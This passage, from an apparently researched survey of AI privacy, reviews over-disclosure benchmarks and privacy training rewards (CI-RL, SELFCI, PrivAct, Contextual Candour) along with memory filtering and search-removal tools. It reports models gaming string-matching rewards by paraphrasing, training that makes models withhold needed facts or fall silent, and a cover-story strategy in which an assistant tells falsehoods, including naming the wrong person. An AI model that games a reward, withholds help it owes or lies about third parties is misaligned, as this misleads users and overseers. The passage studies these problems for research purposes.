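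Combining methods helps. Goel and Gurevych used both a text search and a judge model, and the two agreed on 97.7% of the verdicts about leaks. Switching to a judge from a different company changed only 0.2% of those verdicts. The two methods agreed less often about whether an answer was useful, on 84.8% of verdicts, and in PrivacyLens the judge's agreement with people about helpfulness was only moderate. Leakage among helpful answers is a fairer measure than raw leakage, but it depends on these less reliable judgments of helpfulness.

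Judges also differ in what they count as disclosure. The CIMemories judge counted a fact only if the message stated it in full, while Roh and colleagues' judge also counted anything that a shop could infer. The phrase "single mom" would count as revealing a divorce only in the second test.

### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests measure what an assistant reveals about its user to somebody else, but a few cover information about other people. The secret in ConfAIde is about a colleague, and many of the facts in PiSAs are about coworkers or patients. *IDP-Bench* (2026) is a synthetic test of how models handle information about people connected to the user, such as the friends in a forwarded chat. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts disclosures about third parties separately, but on websites designed to draw out more information than the task needs.

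In all of these, the information comes from somebody's private files or conversations. The dentist's address and divorce come from public pages, and the assistant reports them to its own user. Chen and colleagues measured what agents find on public pages about real people, and Futurism did something similar with Grok, but both asked for the personal details. None of this work covers public details that nobody requested, which isn't surprising given how little privacy research deals with public facts about bystanders. A model's score on CIMemories or AgentCIBench can't show how it handles those details, because a model might guard its user's secrets carefully and still treat everything on the open web as fair to repeat.

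### An illustrative test for search answers

In a hypothetical test, a researcher could invent a few hundred people who deal with the public, such as dentists and roofers, write a few web pages about each one, and give every model the same pages. Inventing the people avoids exposing anyone real, and using the same pages keeps the comparison between models fair.

For the dentist, one page would give the Saturday hours and the booking rule. Others would contain the five personal facts, from the home address to the political donation. The questions would be narrow and ordinary, with no mention of privacy, and some would require a personal fact to answer.

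| Question | The answer needs | The answer should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the practice open on Saturday? | The hours and the booking rule | All five personal facts |
| Which local dentists gave money to this candidate? | The donation | The address, age, divorce and school |
| Is this dentist a good choice for an implant? (The dentist's license is suspended.) | The suspension | All five personal facts |
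| Can you write to this roofer, accept the quote and agree to the deposit? | The recent fraud conviction, with the court and date | The roofer's home address and family |

The researcher would score both columns. An assistant that never mentions anything personal would do well on the Saturday question and fail the other three. One that repeats everything it finds would include all the needed facts, but also all the others. Ebead and colleagues score their simulated conversations on the same principle. In three of their four types of conversation, the model should withhold the information. In the other it should share it, so a model that always withholds fails every conversation of that type.

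Facts that do little harm and little good, such as where the dentist trained, shouldn't count either way. To label the rest, a panel could rate each fact twice, once from the patient's point of view and once from the dentist's. If the two ratings conflict, the fact would go into a separate group, since a single score would hide the disagreement. Revealing a home address shouldn't count the same as revealing an age, so the results should list each kind of detail separately.

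Some pages should attach a private detail to a needed fact, as in the notice about the dentist's surgery, because GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed private details in such cases in PiSAs. Others should describe a second dentist with the same name. If the model mentions the wrong dentist's divorce, the researcher should record both a disclosure and a misattribution.

The researcher would also need to log what each model read. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) finds that models with web search often answer from the short excerpts in the search results without opening the page. If a model never saw the divorce, leaving it out of the answer isn't evidence of restraint. The main test should therefore give the model the full text of the pages. In a separate run, the model could search the same collection of pages, and the researcher could record how many of the surplus facts it came across.

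Because the researcher wrote the pages, a text search could find an exact address or school, and the judge model would be needed only for paraphrases. That would reduce false alarms, which are a bigger problem when leaks are rare. The number of answers also matters, because a model that leaks in 1% of its answers has about a 5% chance of producing no leaks in 300 independent ones. A clean result on 20 or 30 questions would therefore be weak evidence for a product that answers millions. Asking the same question 20 times would show how much the answers vary, but the test would still need a wide range of questions.

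Tests that use invented people and fixed pages can't measure what a model would disclose about someone from its training data or what a live product would search for. Measuring either would require real volunteers, and the model's answers about them might include details about a spouse or child who never agreed to take part.

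## Can training teach a model to answer narrowly?

Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that goes up for needed facts and down for surplus ones. A good test of over-disclosure uses the same kind of score. The process is much like training on ratings, except that a program scores each answer against lists of facts.

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) introduced a method of this kind, CI-RL, in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*. CI-RL and the methods that followed it mostly train assistants to write messages for their users, such as the email to the dentist's practice. No published study appears to have used such a reward to train a model to write search answers about third parties. The example of the dentist's Saturday hours below is an untested illustration of how a reward works.

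### The CI-RL reward

Each training example comes with a list of facts that the message needs, $A$, and a list of facts that it should leave out, $D$. The reward is the share of needed facts that appear minus the share of disallowed facts that appear:

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}$$

For the question about Saturday, the needed facts are the opening hours and the booking rule. The disallowed facts are the home address, the age, the divorce, the children's school and the donation.

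| Answer | Needed facts | Disallowed facts | Reward for coverage alone | CI-RL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours and booking rule | 2 of 2 | 0 of 5 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus the home address and the school | 2 of 2 | 2 of 5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Hours only | 1 of 2 | 0 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full profile | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| No facts at all | 0 of 2 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |

A reward for coverage alone gives the narrow answer and the full profile the same score, so training on it would not teach the model to leave out the divorce. CI-RL scores the narrow answer one point higher.

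However, the full profile and silence both score 0, even though the profile is much worse for the dentist's family. The tie matters less when the model also writes a narrow answer, because CI-RL compares each answer with the average score of all the model's answers to the same request. The profile and the silence then both fall below the average and become less likely. But if the model produces only full profiles and silences, every answer scores 0 and the model learns nothing from that request.

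Another weakness is that all disallowed facts carry the same penalty. Including the home address lowers the score by 0.2, the same as including the dentist's age. Leaving out the booking rule lowers it by 0.5, so an answer that omits the rule scores lower than one that includes it along with where the family lives and where the children go to school.

The penalty for each disallowed fact also shrinks as the list grows. If a search turned up 50 surplus facts about the dentist, the penalty for revealing the address would be only 0.02. People with a lot of personal information online would therefore get the least protection for each fact.

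### What CI-RL achieved

Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), describes the method more fully. GPT-4 wrote all 729 examples, each about an email or chat message in one of ten areas of life, such as health care or work. In one, Sophia Morgan wants to book a restaurant table for a private event. The message needs to include her name, the date and the number of guests, but should leave out a bank reference and notes about how she manages her diabetes.

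The model must reason about each fact before it writes the message, but the program scores only the message. A response in the wrong format gets −1, so a response that reveals nothing earns 0 only if it is formatted correctly. Lan and colleagues used 590 examples for training, 66 to choose the best version of each model, and 73 for the final test.

| Model | Included everything needed | Withheld everything restricted | Did both |
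|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% → 67.2% | 46.9% → 75.0% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% → 82.8% | 38.8% → 89.1% | 24.5% → 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 79.7% | 38.1% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.2% → 64.1% | 51.6% → 78.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. All four models are small, and the best still failed on about a quarter of the messages after training. But the gains are large for so few examples, and three of the four models also included more of what the recipient needed.

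The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, which has longer scenarios. Among messages that the PrivacyLens judge model rated as helpful, training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's leakage rate from 52.4% to 33.9%. Asking the model to reason about privacy norms, without training, reduced it only to 45.7%.

Lan also tried different weights for the two halves of the reward. Revealing a full profile scores lower than revealing nothing if disallowed facts count for more than needed ones, and higher if they count for less. When disallowed facts counted four times as much, Qwen2.5-7B withheld all of them in 82.8% of messages, up from 75.0%. Oddly, halving their weight also raised that share, to 78.1%, and produced the highest share of messages that got everything right (59.4%). With only 73 test examples, differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

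### SELFCI and its two teachers

A reward of 0.6 shows that something was wrong with an answer but doesn't identify which sentence was the problem. *It Takes Two* (2026), from researchers at the Korean university KAIST and the company DeepAuto.ai, proposes a method called SELFCI that gives the model guidance on every token it writes.

SELFCI starts from an ideal in which disallowed facts have no effect on the answer. In symbols,

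$$\pi(\cdot \mid A, D, T) = \pi(\cdot \mid A, T)$$

Here $T$ is the task and $\pi$ gives the probability of each response the model might write. The equation requires these probabilities to be the same whether the model is given all the facts or only the allowed ones. A model that met this ideal would answer the question about Saturday as if it had never been given the divorce filing.

The researchers gave a model all the facts and trained it to imitate its own behavior when it sees only the allowed ones. The model disclosed less, but it also left out much more of what the tasks needed. The researchers argue that deleting the disallowed facts doesn't teach the model which of the remaining facts to use, or why.

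SELFCI therefore adds explanations. For each fact in a training example, the model learns from the label whether the fact is allowed and writes a short reason. The researchers then put the reasons for sharing into one prompt and the reasons for withholding into another. The same model, given each prompt in turn, acts as two teachers, one that leans toward completing the task and one that leans toward discretion. Meanwhile, the model being trained writes a message without seeing any of the reasons. At each token, training moves its probabilities closer to those of both teachers by reducing

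$$\lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{allow}}) + (1-\lambda) \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{disallow}})$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the first teacher, and the main experiments use 0.5. The model leaves out needed facts when it learns only from the discreet teacher, and it leaks when it learns only from the other.

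If the teachers stay fixed, the best the model can do is to match a combination of the two, in which each option's probability is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{allow}}^{\lambda} \cdot \pi_{\text{disallow}}^{1-\lambda}$$

Because the probabilities are multiplied, an option that either teacher considers very unlikely stays unlikely. Suppose the model has just given the dentist's hours and can now mention the booking rule, mention the divorce, or stop. With some made-up probabilities, the combination looks like this:

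| Next step | First teacher | Discreet teacher | Simple average | SELFCI's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking rule | 60% | 30% | 45% | 57% |
| Divorce | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 7% |
| Stop | 10% | 69% | 39.5% | 35% |

Compared with a simple average, the target makes a mention of the divorce less than half as likely and a mention of the booking rule more likely. In practice the teachers change slowly as the model improves, so this is only approximate.

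The researchers trained seven models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the CI-RL examples. With every model, SELFCI produced more messages that were fully correct than CI-RL did. These are the results for four of the models.

| Model | Fully correct before training | After CI-RL | After SELFCI | Included everything needed, before → after SELFCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3% | 43.3% | 53.4% | 68.2% → 62.2% |
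| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% | 64.4% | 66.3% | 52.6% → 81.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36.2% | 45.2% | 55.3% | 65.8% → 64.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 57.3% | 75.3% → 69.3% |

*It Takes Two* slightly overstates these results by presenting them as privacy without a loss of usefulness. The share of messages that included everything needed fell for four of the seven models, by up to 10 points.

The explanations seem to help. When the teachers got only lists of allowed and disallowed facts, the share of fully correct messages fell by about 4 percentage points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 12 for Qwen3-4B. A model may learn more from a note explaining why a receptionist doesn't need to hear about a lost job than from a label that forbids mentioning it.

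The most striking result comes from CIMemories, where the researchers measured the share of facts that Qwen3-4B-Instruct revealed in the wrong place at least once over five runs. After 48 tasks, that share was about 26% for the original model, 21% after CI-RL and under 5% after SELFCI. These figures don't measure how complete the messages were, but on the CI-RL test the same model's messages were hardly less complete than before training.

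In a separate comparison, SELFCI also improved models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, although the smallest gained less because it was worse at learning from the explanations. Nobody has published a similar result for a model as large as those behind the leading assistants.

### When training makes a model withhold too much

Penalizing leaks more heavily is an easy way to break the tie between a full profile and silence, but it can make silence the better choice. Suppose a complete answer earns 1, silence earns 0, and revealing the dentist's home address costs $w$. If the model's answers include the address with probability $p$, the average reward for answering is

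$$1 - wp$$

Staying silent scores higher than answering whenever $p$ is greater than $1/w$. With a penalty of 2, answering is worthwhile unless the model reveals the address more than half the time. With a penalty of 20, silence is better once the risk exceeds 5%. A model that is still bad at leaving things out could therefore learn to refuse before it learns which details to omit.

*PrivAct* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses an especially strict reward. A response that reveals any sensitive fact gets a negative score, which drops further the more helpful the response is. Otherwise, the score rises with helpfulness. The full profile of the dentist would score −1 and silence would score at least 0, so they don't tie. But a fully helpful answer with just one personal detail would also score −1, so once the answer includes the age, adding the address and the school doesn't lower the score.

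Cheng and colleagues report that training reduced leakage of personal details by up to 12.32% in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, while helpfulness stayed about the same. They built their training data by comparing better and worse drafts of the same message, which may have helped the models produce responses that were both helpful and discreet.

Over-correction is easier to see in *PrivacyAlign* because Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) scored leaks and omissions separately. They retrained three small models with CI-RL and with two rewards based on human judgments. One reward came from a model trained on those judgments. The other came from a judge model that read what people had said about two earlier responses to the same request before scoring a new one.

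| Model and reward | Leaked something | Omitted something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| With CI-RL | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| With the reward model | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
| With the judge and human comments | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| With CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
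| With the reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| With the judge and human comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

CI-RL and the reward model both reduced leaks partly by making the models withhold more. People had marked few omissions, so Tamber and colleagues trained the reward model only on leaks and overall preferences. That is most likely why it encouraged withholding, since it learned little about penalizing responses that left out useful facts. The judge with human comments did best, but even with that reward, Qwen3-8B left out needed information more often than before training.

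In an example from *It Takes Two*, a patient asks an assistant to send updated contact details to a doctor's office. The model trained with CI-RL treats the home address as optional and leaves it out, although the office needs it. SELFCI's version sends the name, phone number and address and omits the medical history. In a search answer, the equivalent of omitting the address would be to leave out the roofer's fraud conviction because it is a fact about a person.

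Much stronger models do better even without this training. GPT-5.5 neither leaked nor omitted anything in 63.2% of its responses on the same test, about twice the best share in the table. Training may help a strong model less, because it has fewer mistakes to correct, or it may help just as much. The experiments can't show which, because they used small models.

### Gaming the reward

The CI-RL reward program checks for specific strings, so a model can avoid a penalty by rewording a fact. In Sophia Morgan's example, the string for her medical notes is "Diabetes_Management_DrLee". A message telling the restaurant that she has diabetes wouldn't contain that string, so the model would lose no points.

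Tamber and colleagues found other faults in the lists. About 10% of the disallowed entries are four characters or shorter, such as "john" or "202", and could match unrelated text. In 37 of the 729 examples, the same text counts as both needed and disallowed. In one hotel booking, for instance, the model earns a reward for mentioning "250 attendees" in one field and a penalty for using the same words in another.

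These faults add noise to training, but they probably don't explain most of CI-RL's gains. If the models had mainly learned to paraphrase private facts, a judge that reads for meaning would still have found the leaks. PrivacyLens used such a judge, as did Tamber and colleagues, and both found fewer leaks after training.

*Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) addresses paraphrase in its reward, which uses a judge model to check a response against each fact the reader isn't allowed to see. The reward penalizes exact disclosures most, paraphrases less, and rounded or softened versions least. It can also add a penalty for details that identify a person. The penalty adds up the leaks instead of measuring the share of disallowed facts that leaked, so a long list of disallowed facts doesn't dilute the penalty for each one, although leaks beyond the few worst count for less.

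Penalizing a model less for revealing approximate information makes sense when the information is a company's profit margin, but not always when it is about a person. "The big white house opposite the school" isn't a dentist's exact address, but it's enough for someone standing on the street to find the house.

### Who decides which facts are allowed

The quality of a reward depends on its labels. GPT-4 generated the labels for CI-RL, and SELFCI reused them, so models trained on them learn GPT-4's judgments about what to share. In Sophia's example, GPT-4 labeled her diabetes as information the restaurant shouldn't receive. But the example also includes a chat in which she asks her doctor to adjust her diet for the event, so a person might reasonably think the restaurant should know.

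PrivAct takes its list of sensitive facts from PrivacyLens, where Tamber and colleagues found a labeling mistake. In the example, a user asks an assistant to email a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation. The labels mark her available dates, her questions for the doctor and her partner's relevant family history as sensitive, so a model can score well only by leaving out the details she asked it to send.

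Tamber and colleagues collected their own data by recruiting 599 people to compare pairs of messages in 1,350 invented scenarios. Two annotators agreed about 78% of the time on whether a message leaked something and 76% on whether it omitted something. The annotators saw the two messages but not the files the assistant had read, so they mostly noticed an omission only when the other message included the missing fact. If two answers about Saturday both left out the booking rule, annotators working this way would probably mark both as complete.

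Some of these scenarios concern third parties. In one, an aid worker asks an assistant to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 added notes from the children's malnutrition screening. These appeared in an outgoing message rather than a search answer, but they were still personal details that nobody had requested and the officer didn't need. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, after training with the judge and human comments, sent only the requested fields.

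All three annotators who compared two similar emails for this scenario preferred the one without the medical notes. This suggests people can protect the privacy of someone who isn't there to object. But the annotators had been told to look for leaks, so their preference doesn't show whether ordinary users rating a search answer would mark it down for mentioning a divorce.

### Rewarding shorter answers

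Labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every fact a web search might turn up. A developer could instead reward the model for including the needed facts and subtract a little for each word. The narrow answer about Saturday would then score higher than the full profile, without anyone having to decide which facts are private.

But a per-word penalty depends on a statement's length, not its harm. "The dentist is divorced" is four words, while "Saturday patients must book by phone at least two days in advance" is twelve. At 0.01 per word, the penalty is 0.04 for the divorce and 0.12 for the booking rule. Training would still favor including the booking rule if it also adds 0.5 to the reward for coverage, but if the developer forgot to list it as needed, it would be among the first details the model learned to omit. A penalty of 0.04 is also so small that a slight preference for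 interesting answers elsewhere in the training could outweigh it.

Length also seems to be a poor guide to what an answer discloses. Kim and Kim found that when GPT-5's answers became half as long, about half of their explanations were still outside the request. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ways of keeping a secret and found that replies that left the secret out averaged 108 tokens, while replies that replaced it with a cover story averaged 91.

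Researchers who train models for privacy have had to guard against answers that are too short. Tamber and colleagues subtracted points when a message was less than half the average length of two reference messages, because a nearly empty message leaks nothing. Srivastav and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum length. A mild length penalty seems useful for removing padding, but training also needs a separate penalty for personal details and a reward for the facts the user needs.

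### How much information is enough?

Xiao and colleagues call a reply sufficient if it achieves the user's goal and satisfies the recipient while revealing as little as possible. Suppose an employee wants time off for a job interview and doesn't want the manager to know. In their terms, an assistant can leave out the reason (suppression), give a vague one (generalization), or make one up, such as a professional training session (pseudonymization).

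The study tested prompts, not training. Seven models wrote replies in 792 scenarios, and a simulated recipient asked two rounds of natural follow-up questions. Another model then tried to guess the secret. The overall score is the privacy score multiplied by the usefulness score.

| Strategy | Overall score after follow-up | Rise in exact guesses after follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.694 | 6.2 points |
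| Suppression | 0.730 | 8.3 points |
| Generalization | 0.664 | 11.8 points |
| Pseudonymization | 0.764 | 3.9 points |

Vague replies sounded evasive and led to further questions, and the models then revealed more. This is a good reason to test whole conversations. The cover story did better overall, mainly because recipients found it satisfying, but suppression protected privacy best for all seven models, even after the follow-up questions.

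The obvious objection is that a cover story, such as falsely claiming to be at a training session, is a lie. Xiao and colleagues reply that people manage what others know about them all the time, for example by telling a manager about a "personal appointment" instead of a therapy session. But that statement is vague and true, which makes it a generalization, the strategy that scored worst, rather than a cover story.

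They also limit made-up details to the user's own affairs, but one of their sample conversations breaks this rule. In it, a user's partner asks about a colleague who was disciplined for sharing confidential information, and the assistant replies that it was someone else and names that person.

In a search answer about a dentist, a cover story would be a false statement about a third party, which is worse than many true ones. Suppression works much better here than in Xiao and colleagues' scenarios, because a patient who asked about Saturday won't notice that the answer leaves out a divorce, whereas a manager may notice that a request for time off gives no reason. Generalization is also useful when a private fact explains a needed one. If the practice is closed while the dentist recovers from surgery, the answer can just say "closed this Saturday".

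### What training for search answers would need

*Contextual Candour* comes closest to this problem, because its models answer questions from documents that mix public and private information. Srivastav and colleagues trained them on company and medical records, with rules about what each kind of reader may see, so an intern and an executive who ask the same question should get different answers. The trained models disclosed an appropriate amount in 53% to 90% of cases, compared with 7% to 51% for other methods.

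Those rules depend on the reader's job, but a search assistant usually knows only the question. The reward can even encourage over-answering. It penalizes an answer to an executive that contains too few figures, with a minimum of 12 in one example, even if the executive asked for only one. The executive may be allowed to see the other figures, but that isn't a reason to include them.

Training for search answers would therefore need examples in which the details that belong in the answer depend on the question. A developer could pair the same pages about a dentist with several questions, only some of which require mentioning the donation. Otherwise, the model might learn never to mention donations. Some examples should also reward an unrequested warning, such as the one about the roofer's fraud conviction.

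The labels would have to reflect the interests of the person described as well as the user's. In most CI-RL examples these are the same person, so labels that protect the user are enough. One exception is a professor who asks for an email to a colleague about keeping students engaged, where the students' names are labeled as information to leave out. The format can therefore handle third parties, but the private facts in this example come from the professor's own notes, not from public web pages.

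The reward should penalize disclosing a home address more than disclosing an age, and it should add a penalty for combinations that are especially revealing, such as the address with the Saturday hours. None of the rewards described here does this. CI-RL and *Contextual Candour* check facts one at a time, and PrivAct counts how many appear.

SELFCI's ideal suits search answers in that a developer who writes the pages can produce two versions, with and without the divorce, and train the model to give the same answer to both. But the ideal is too strict when a private detail helps distinguish two dentists. Removing a birthplace from the page may rightly change the answer, because the model can no longer reliably match the hours to the right dentist. The training would have to let the model use such a detail without repeating it.

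Developers would also need to repeat the tests after any later fine-tuning, because Goel and colleagues' experiments with proactive assistants suggest that fine-tuning could undo the earlier training.

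## What can be changed outside the model?

Developers can also keep personal details out of answers by changing the software around the model. For example, an assistant can tell a patient about a dentist's divorce only if that detail gets from a court file or a stored memory into the text the model works from, and then into the answer. A company can block the detail at any of these points, usually without retraining the model. The surrounding software can matter a great deal, as it did when Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 in four different agent programs.

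### Leaving out people-search sites

In January 2026, Sherman, a scholar in residence at the privacy group EPIC, asked chatbot companies to stop helping people find strangers' home addresses through data brokers. He doesn't specify a mechanism, but a simple one would be for the search tool to keep a list of people-search sites and discard results from them before they reach the model.

A blocklist that keeps data-broker sites out of an assistant's search results would take little work to add. It would probably have changed Futurism's results, since at least some of the addresses Grok gave came from a data broker. It would also keep out the relatives' names and phone numbers listed on the same pages. No published test appears to have compared an assistant with and without such a blocklist.

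Blocking people-search sites would protect the dentist less. Such a site might supply the home address and the age, but the address is also in a property register, and the other three facts come from a court file, a donation register and a newspaper. A developer could block court and property records as well, but the assistant would then miss the roofer's fraud conviction. Even blocking only people-search sites would make it harder to tell apart two people with the same name, because ages and former addresses help to distinguish them. It also wouldn't affect anything the model had stored from its training data.

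An assistant can also refer people to these sites without reading the sites itself. Sherman asked four chatbots whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four refused. When he asked Gemini 3 Flash where else he could look, it named Whitepages, TruePeopleSearch, Spokeo and AnyWho. GPT-5.2 described people-search services in general terms, then listed ten by name when he asked. He never gave the chatbots a person's name, so the refusals are weak evidence of how they handle a real search. Referring people to these sites is a problem mainly when they are already looking for an address, which the patient isn't.

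### Asking Google to remove a page

People can also ask a search engine to stop showing a page about them. In Google's "Results about you" tool, they enter their name and the contact details they want to monitor. Google regularly checks its results for matches and can notify them when it finds one, and they can request its removal. *Stay in control of your personal information online* (Wong, 2026) reports that over 10 million people have used the tool, which Google extended in February 2026 to cover passport, driver's license and Social Security numbers.

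The dentist could use Google's removal tool against a people-search page that lists the home address. But Google won't remove pages owned by government institutions or newspapers, so the property register and the newspaper profile would stay. The tool doesn't cover the divorce, the donation or the school. People can report other private or sensitive content through a separate form, but Google removes only what violates its personal content policies.

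Google's help page for the tool mentions only search results, not AI Overviews or AI Mode, Google's conversational search. According to Google's guide for website owners, these features retrieve pages from the ordinary Search index, and a page can appear in them only if Google could also show it in Search with a snippet. After most approved removals, the page no longer appears for any search, so it will probably drop out of generated answers too, though Google doesn't promise this. *AI features and your website* describes the same requirement as a condition for appearing as a supporting link, which leaves open whether a page could influence an answer without being linked.

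If a page also contains valuable content or information about other people, Google may hide it only from searches that include the person's name. A patient who asks about "the dental practice on Mill Street" hasn't typed the dentist's name, so the page could still contribute to the answer. The model might also add the name in one of its own queries, and Google doesn't explain whether the restriction covers those. The *Google Spain* ruling has much the same gap because it also applies to searches for a person's name.

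If Google refuses a removal request, the page remains available to both kinds of search. In a 2026 post on Google's developer forum, *AI Overview = hidden Gemini chatbot that collects and links my personal information*, a user describes searching for their own alias with the words "real name". An AI Overview gave the name and cited an anti-spam database. The user then asked Google to remove the database page, which "Results about you" had already flagged, and Google refused. Nobody appears to have confirmed this account. It also isn't a case of over-answering, because the user searched for the name.

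The Gemini app has its own procedure, described in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. People with rights under laws such as the GDPR can object to the use of their data or ask Google to correct a response, through its help center or a menu below the response. The dentist can't use the menu because he or she never sees what Gemini told the patient. Even if Google removes a page from its search results, other companies' assistants may still find it through a different search provider.

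Website owners have more control than the people their pages describe. *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Google began rolling out a setting worldwide that lets a site withdraw from AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in ordinary search. UK regulators now require this option, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now*. A people-search company might use it to make visitors come to its own site, but the people it lists can't make that choice. If a newspaper used it, Google's generated answers would lose the dentist's opening hours as well as the children's school. The newspaper might also lose readers, because Google has started showing Top Stories inside some AI Overviews.

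### Checking memories before the model sees them

In CIMemories, telling GPT-5 to share only what was necessary made its messages less complete. Another option is to choose which memories reach the model.

Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna. They loaded the personal facts from the 729 CI-RL examples into several memory systems and had an agent write a message for each example. They also added a recall rule to one of these systems, their own prototype MilaMem. After MilaMem found the memories related to a task, a language model checked each one. The checker passed on sensitive information only if the task clearly needed it, and withheld the memory when unsure.

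| Memory system | Protected facts leaked | Needed facts included | Helpful messages | Helpful messages without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.20% | 26.45% | 33.88% | 33.20% |
| Whole history in the prompt | 50.78% | 96.54% | 94.65% | 29.08% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 53.34% | 96.07% | 94.79% | 26.75% |
| MilaMem | 35.32% | 63.13% | 74.90% | 30.86% |
| MilaMem with the recall rule | 16.67% | 57.49% | 70.10% | 45.95% |

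The rule cut the share of leaked facts by more than half and lowered helpfulness by about five points. Among helpful messages, the share with a leak fell from about 59% to 34%. That seems a good trade for most users, although a third is still a lot. Surprisingly, without the rule, every memory system produced fewer messages that were both helpful and free of leaks than an agent with no memory (last column).

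These results come from one run of each system, graded by GPT-4o mini. MilaMem already passed on far fewer of the needed facts than HippoRAG 2 did, and Goel, Lavoie and colleagues didn't try the rule with any other system, so it might help more or do more harm elsewhere. The rule also requires extra language model processing every time the assistant recalls something.

The rule's main weakness is that it passes or withholds whole entries, and MilaMem stores each conversation turn as one entry. Suppose a user once wrote, "Book my dentist visits on Saturdays, because I lost my job and spend the week at interviews." The assistant needs to know the user prefers Saturdays to book a visit, but the receptionist shouldn't learn why. The rule can only give the model both facts or neither. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues suggest that a later version could delete one fact or make it vaguer, and keep the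 rest.

All of these tasks were messages written on the user's behalf. If a user once mentioned the dentist's divorce in a complaint, the same check could in principle keep it out of a later answer, but HEAMS didn't test that. Asking the assistant to forget the divorce is unreliable. MilaMem carried out 47% of deletion requests, another system carried out 19%, and the other three carried out none, although some of those failures may be due to how the researchers connected the systems.

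A rule can limit what the assistant stores in the first place. When users banned a category of information, such as health, MilaMem could later recall at most 15.63% of the banned facts, but it also lost about 16% of the permitted ones. A user could presumably protect other people, such as the dentist, by banning facts about them, but few users have a reason to do so.

### Grouping memories by topic

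Rearranging the assistant's memories takes fewer resources. Many assistants put everything they remember about a user into the prompt as one list. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model sorts the list under headings such as health, finance and employment, and can add a new heading when none fits. The assistant still sees every memory.

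Across seven models, the headings reduced the average share of answers inappropriately influenced by an unrelated memory from 56.2% to 47.4%. Failures to use a relevant memory also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. Hannoon and colleagues also tried including only the memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. That cut inappropriate influence to 24.4%, but the models then failed to use a relevant memory properly 71.3% of the time.

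Headings help only a little, but they also have little downside. Unlike most tests of memory, this one measures answers to the user rather than messages to someone else, so it is closer to over-answering. The headings work worst when a memory belongs under several of them. A complaint that a dentist's divorce has made appointments hard to get could go under health, schedule or social life, and a question about Saturday would make any of those look relevant. The test used at most about 16 memories per question, while a long-time user may have hundreds.

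### Rewriting the query

Personal facts also leave the user's device in the question itself. In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) put a small model on the device to rewrite each question before it goes to a stronger remote model. The device then combines the remote answer with the original question. For example, the small model should keep a peanut allergy in a request for hiking snacks but delete it from a request for a program that renames files.

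Their benchmark has 3,167 questions, most of them synthetic. Each comes with a list of facts that the remote model needs and a list of sensitive facts that it doesn't. Sending one of the sensitive facts counts as over-disclosure, and deleting a needed fact counts as over-removal. A program looks for each fact by comparing both words and meaning, so a paraphrase can also count as a match.

Huang and colleagues trained the rewriter with a reward built from the same two lists:

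$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if any surplus fact remains} \\ \rho^{\alpha} \cdot \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - \ell/\ell^{*}}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of needed facts that the rewritten question keeps, $\ell$ is its length, and $\ell^{*}$ is the length of a model rewrite prepared in advance. The exponent $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, so the first few needed facts add the most to the reward. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, keeping one of four needed facts would earn 0.5 and keeping all four would earn 1. A question twice as long as the prepared one would keep only 37% of its reward, so the rewriter can't score well by padding.

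Both parts of the reward were necessary. Removing the penalty for surplus facts raised the share of general questions with a leak from 8.0% to 49.7%. Without the reward for needed facts, the rewriter deleted too much, and the share of needed facts it kept in medical questions fell from 71.0% to 29.9%.

Huang and colleagues compared the trained rewriter with two prompt-based methods, PAPILLON and PUFT, and with Presidio, Microsoft's standard tool for removing personal information. The results for the prompt-based methods come from tests with a 7-billion-parameter model.

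| Method | General questions with a leak | Needed facts kept | Medical questions with a leak | Needed facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 89.6% | 96.2% | 1.8% | 95.3% |
| PAPILLON | 6.9% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 80.6% |
| PUFT | 7.6% | 50.1% | 20.3% | 27.8% |
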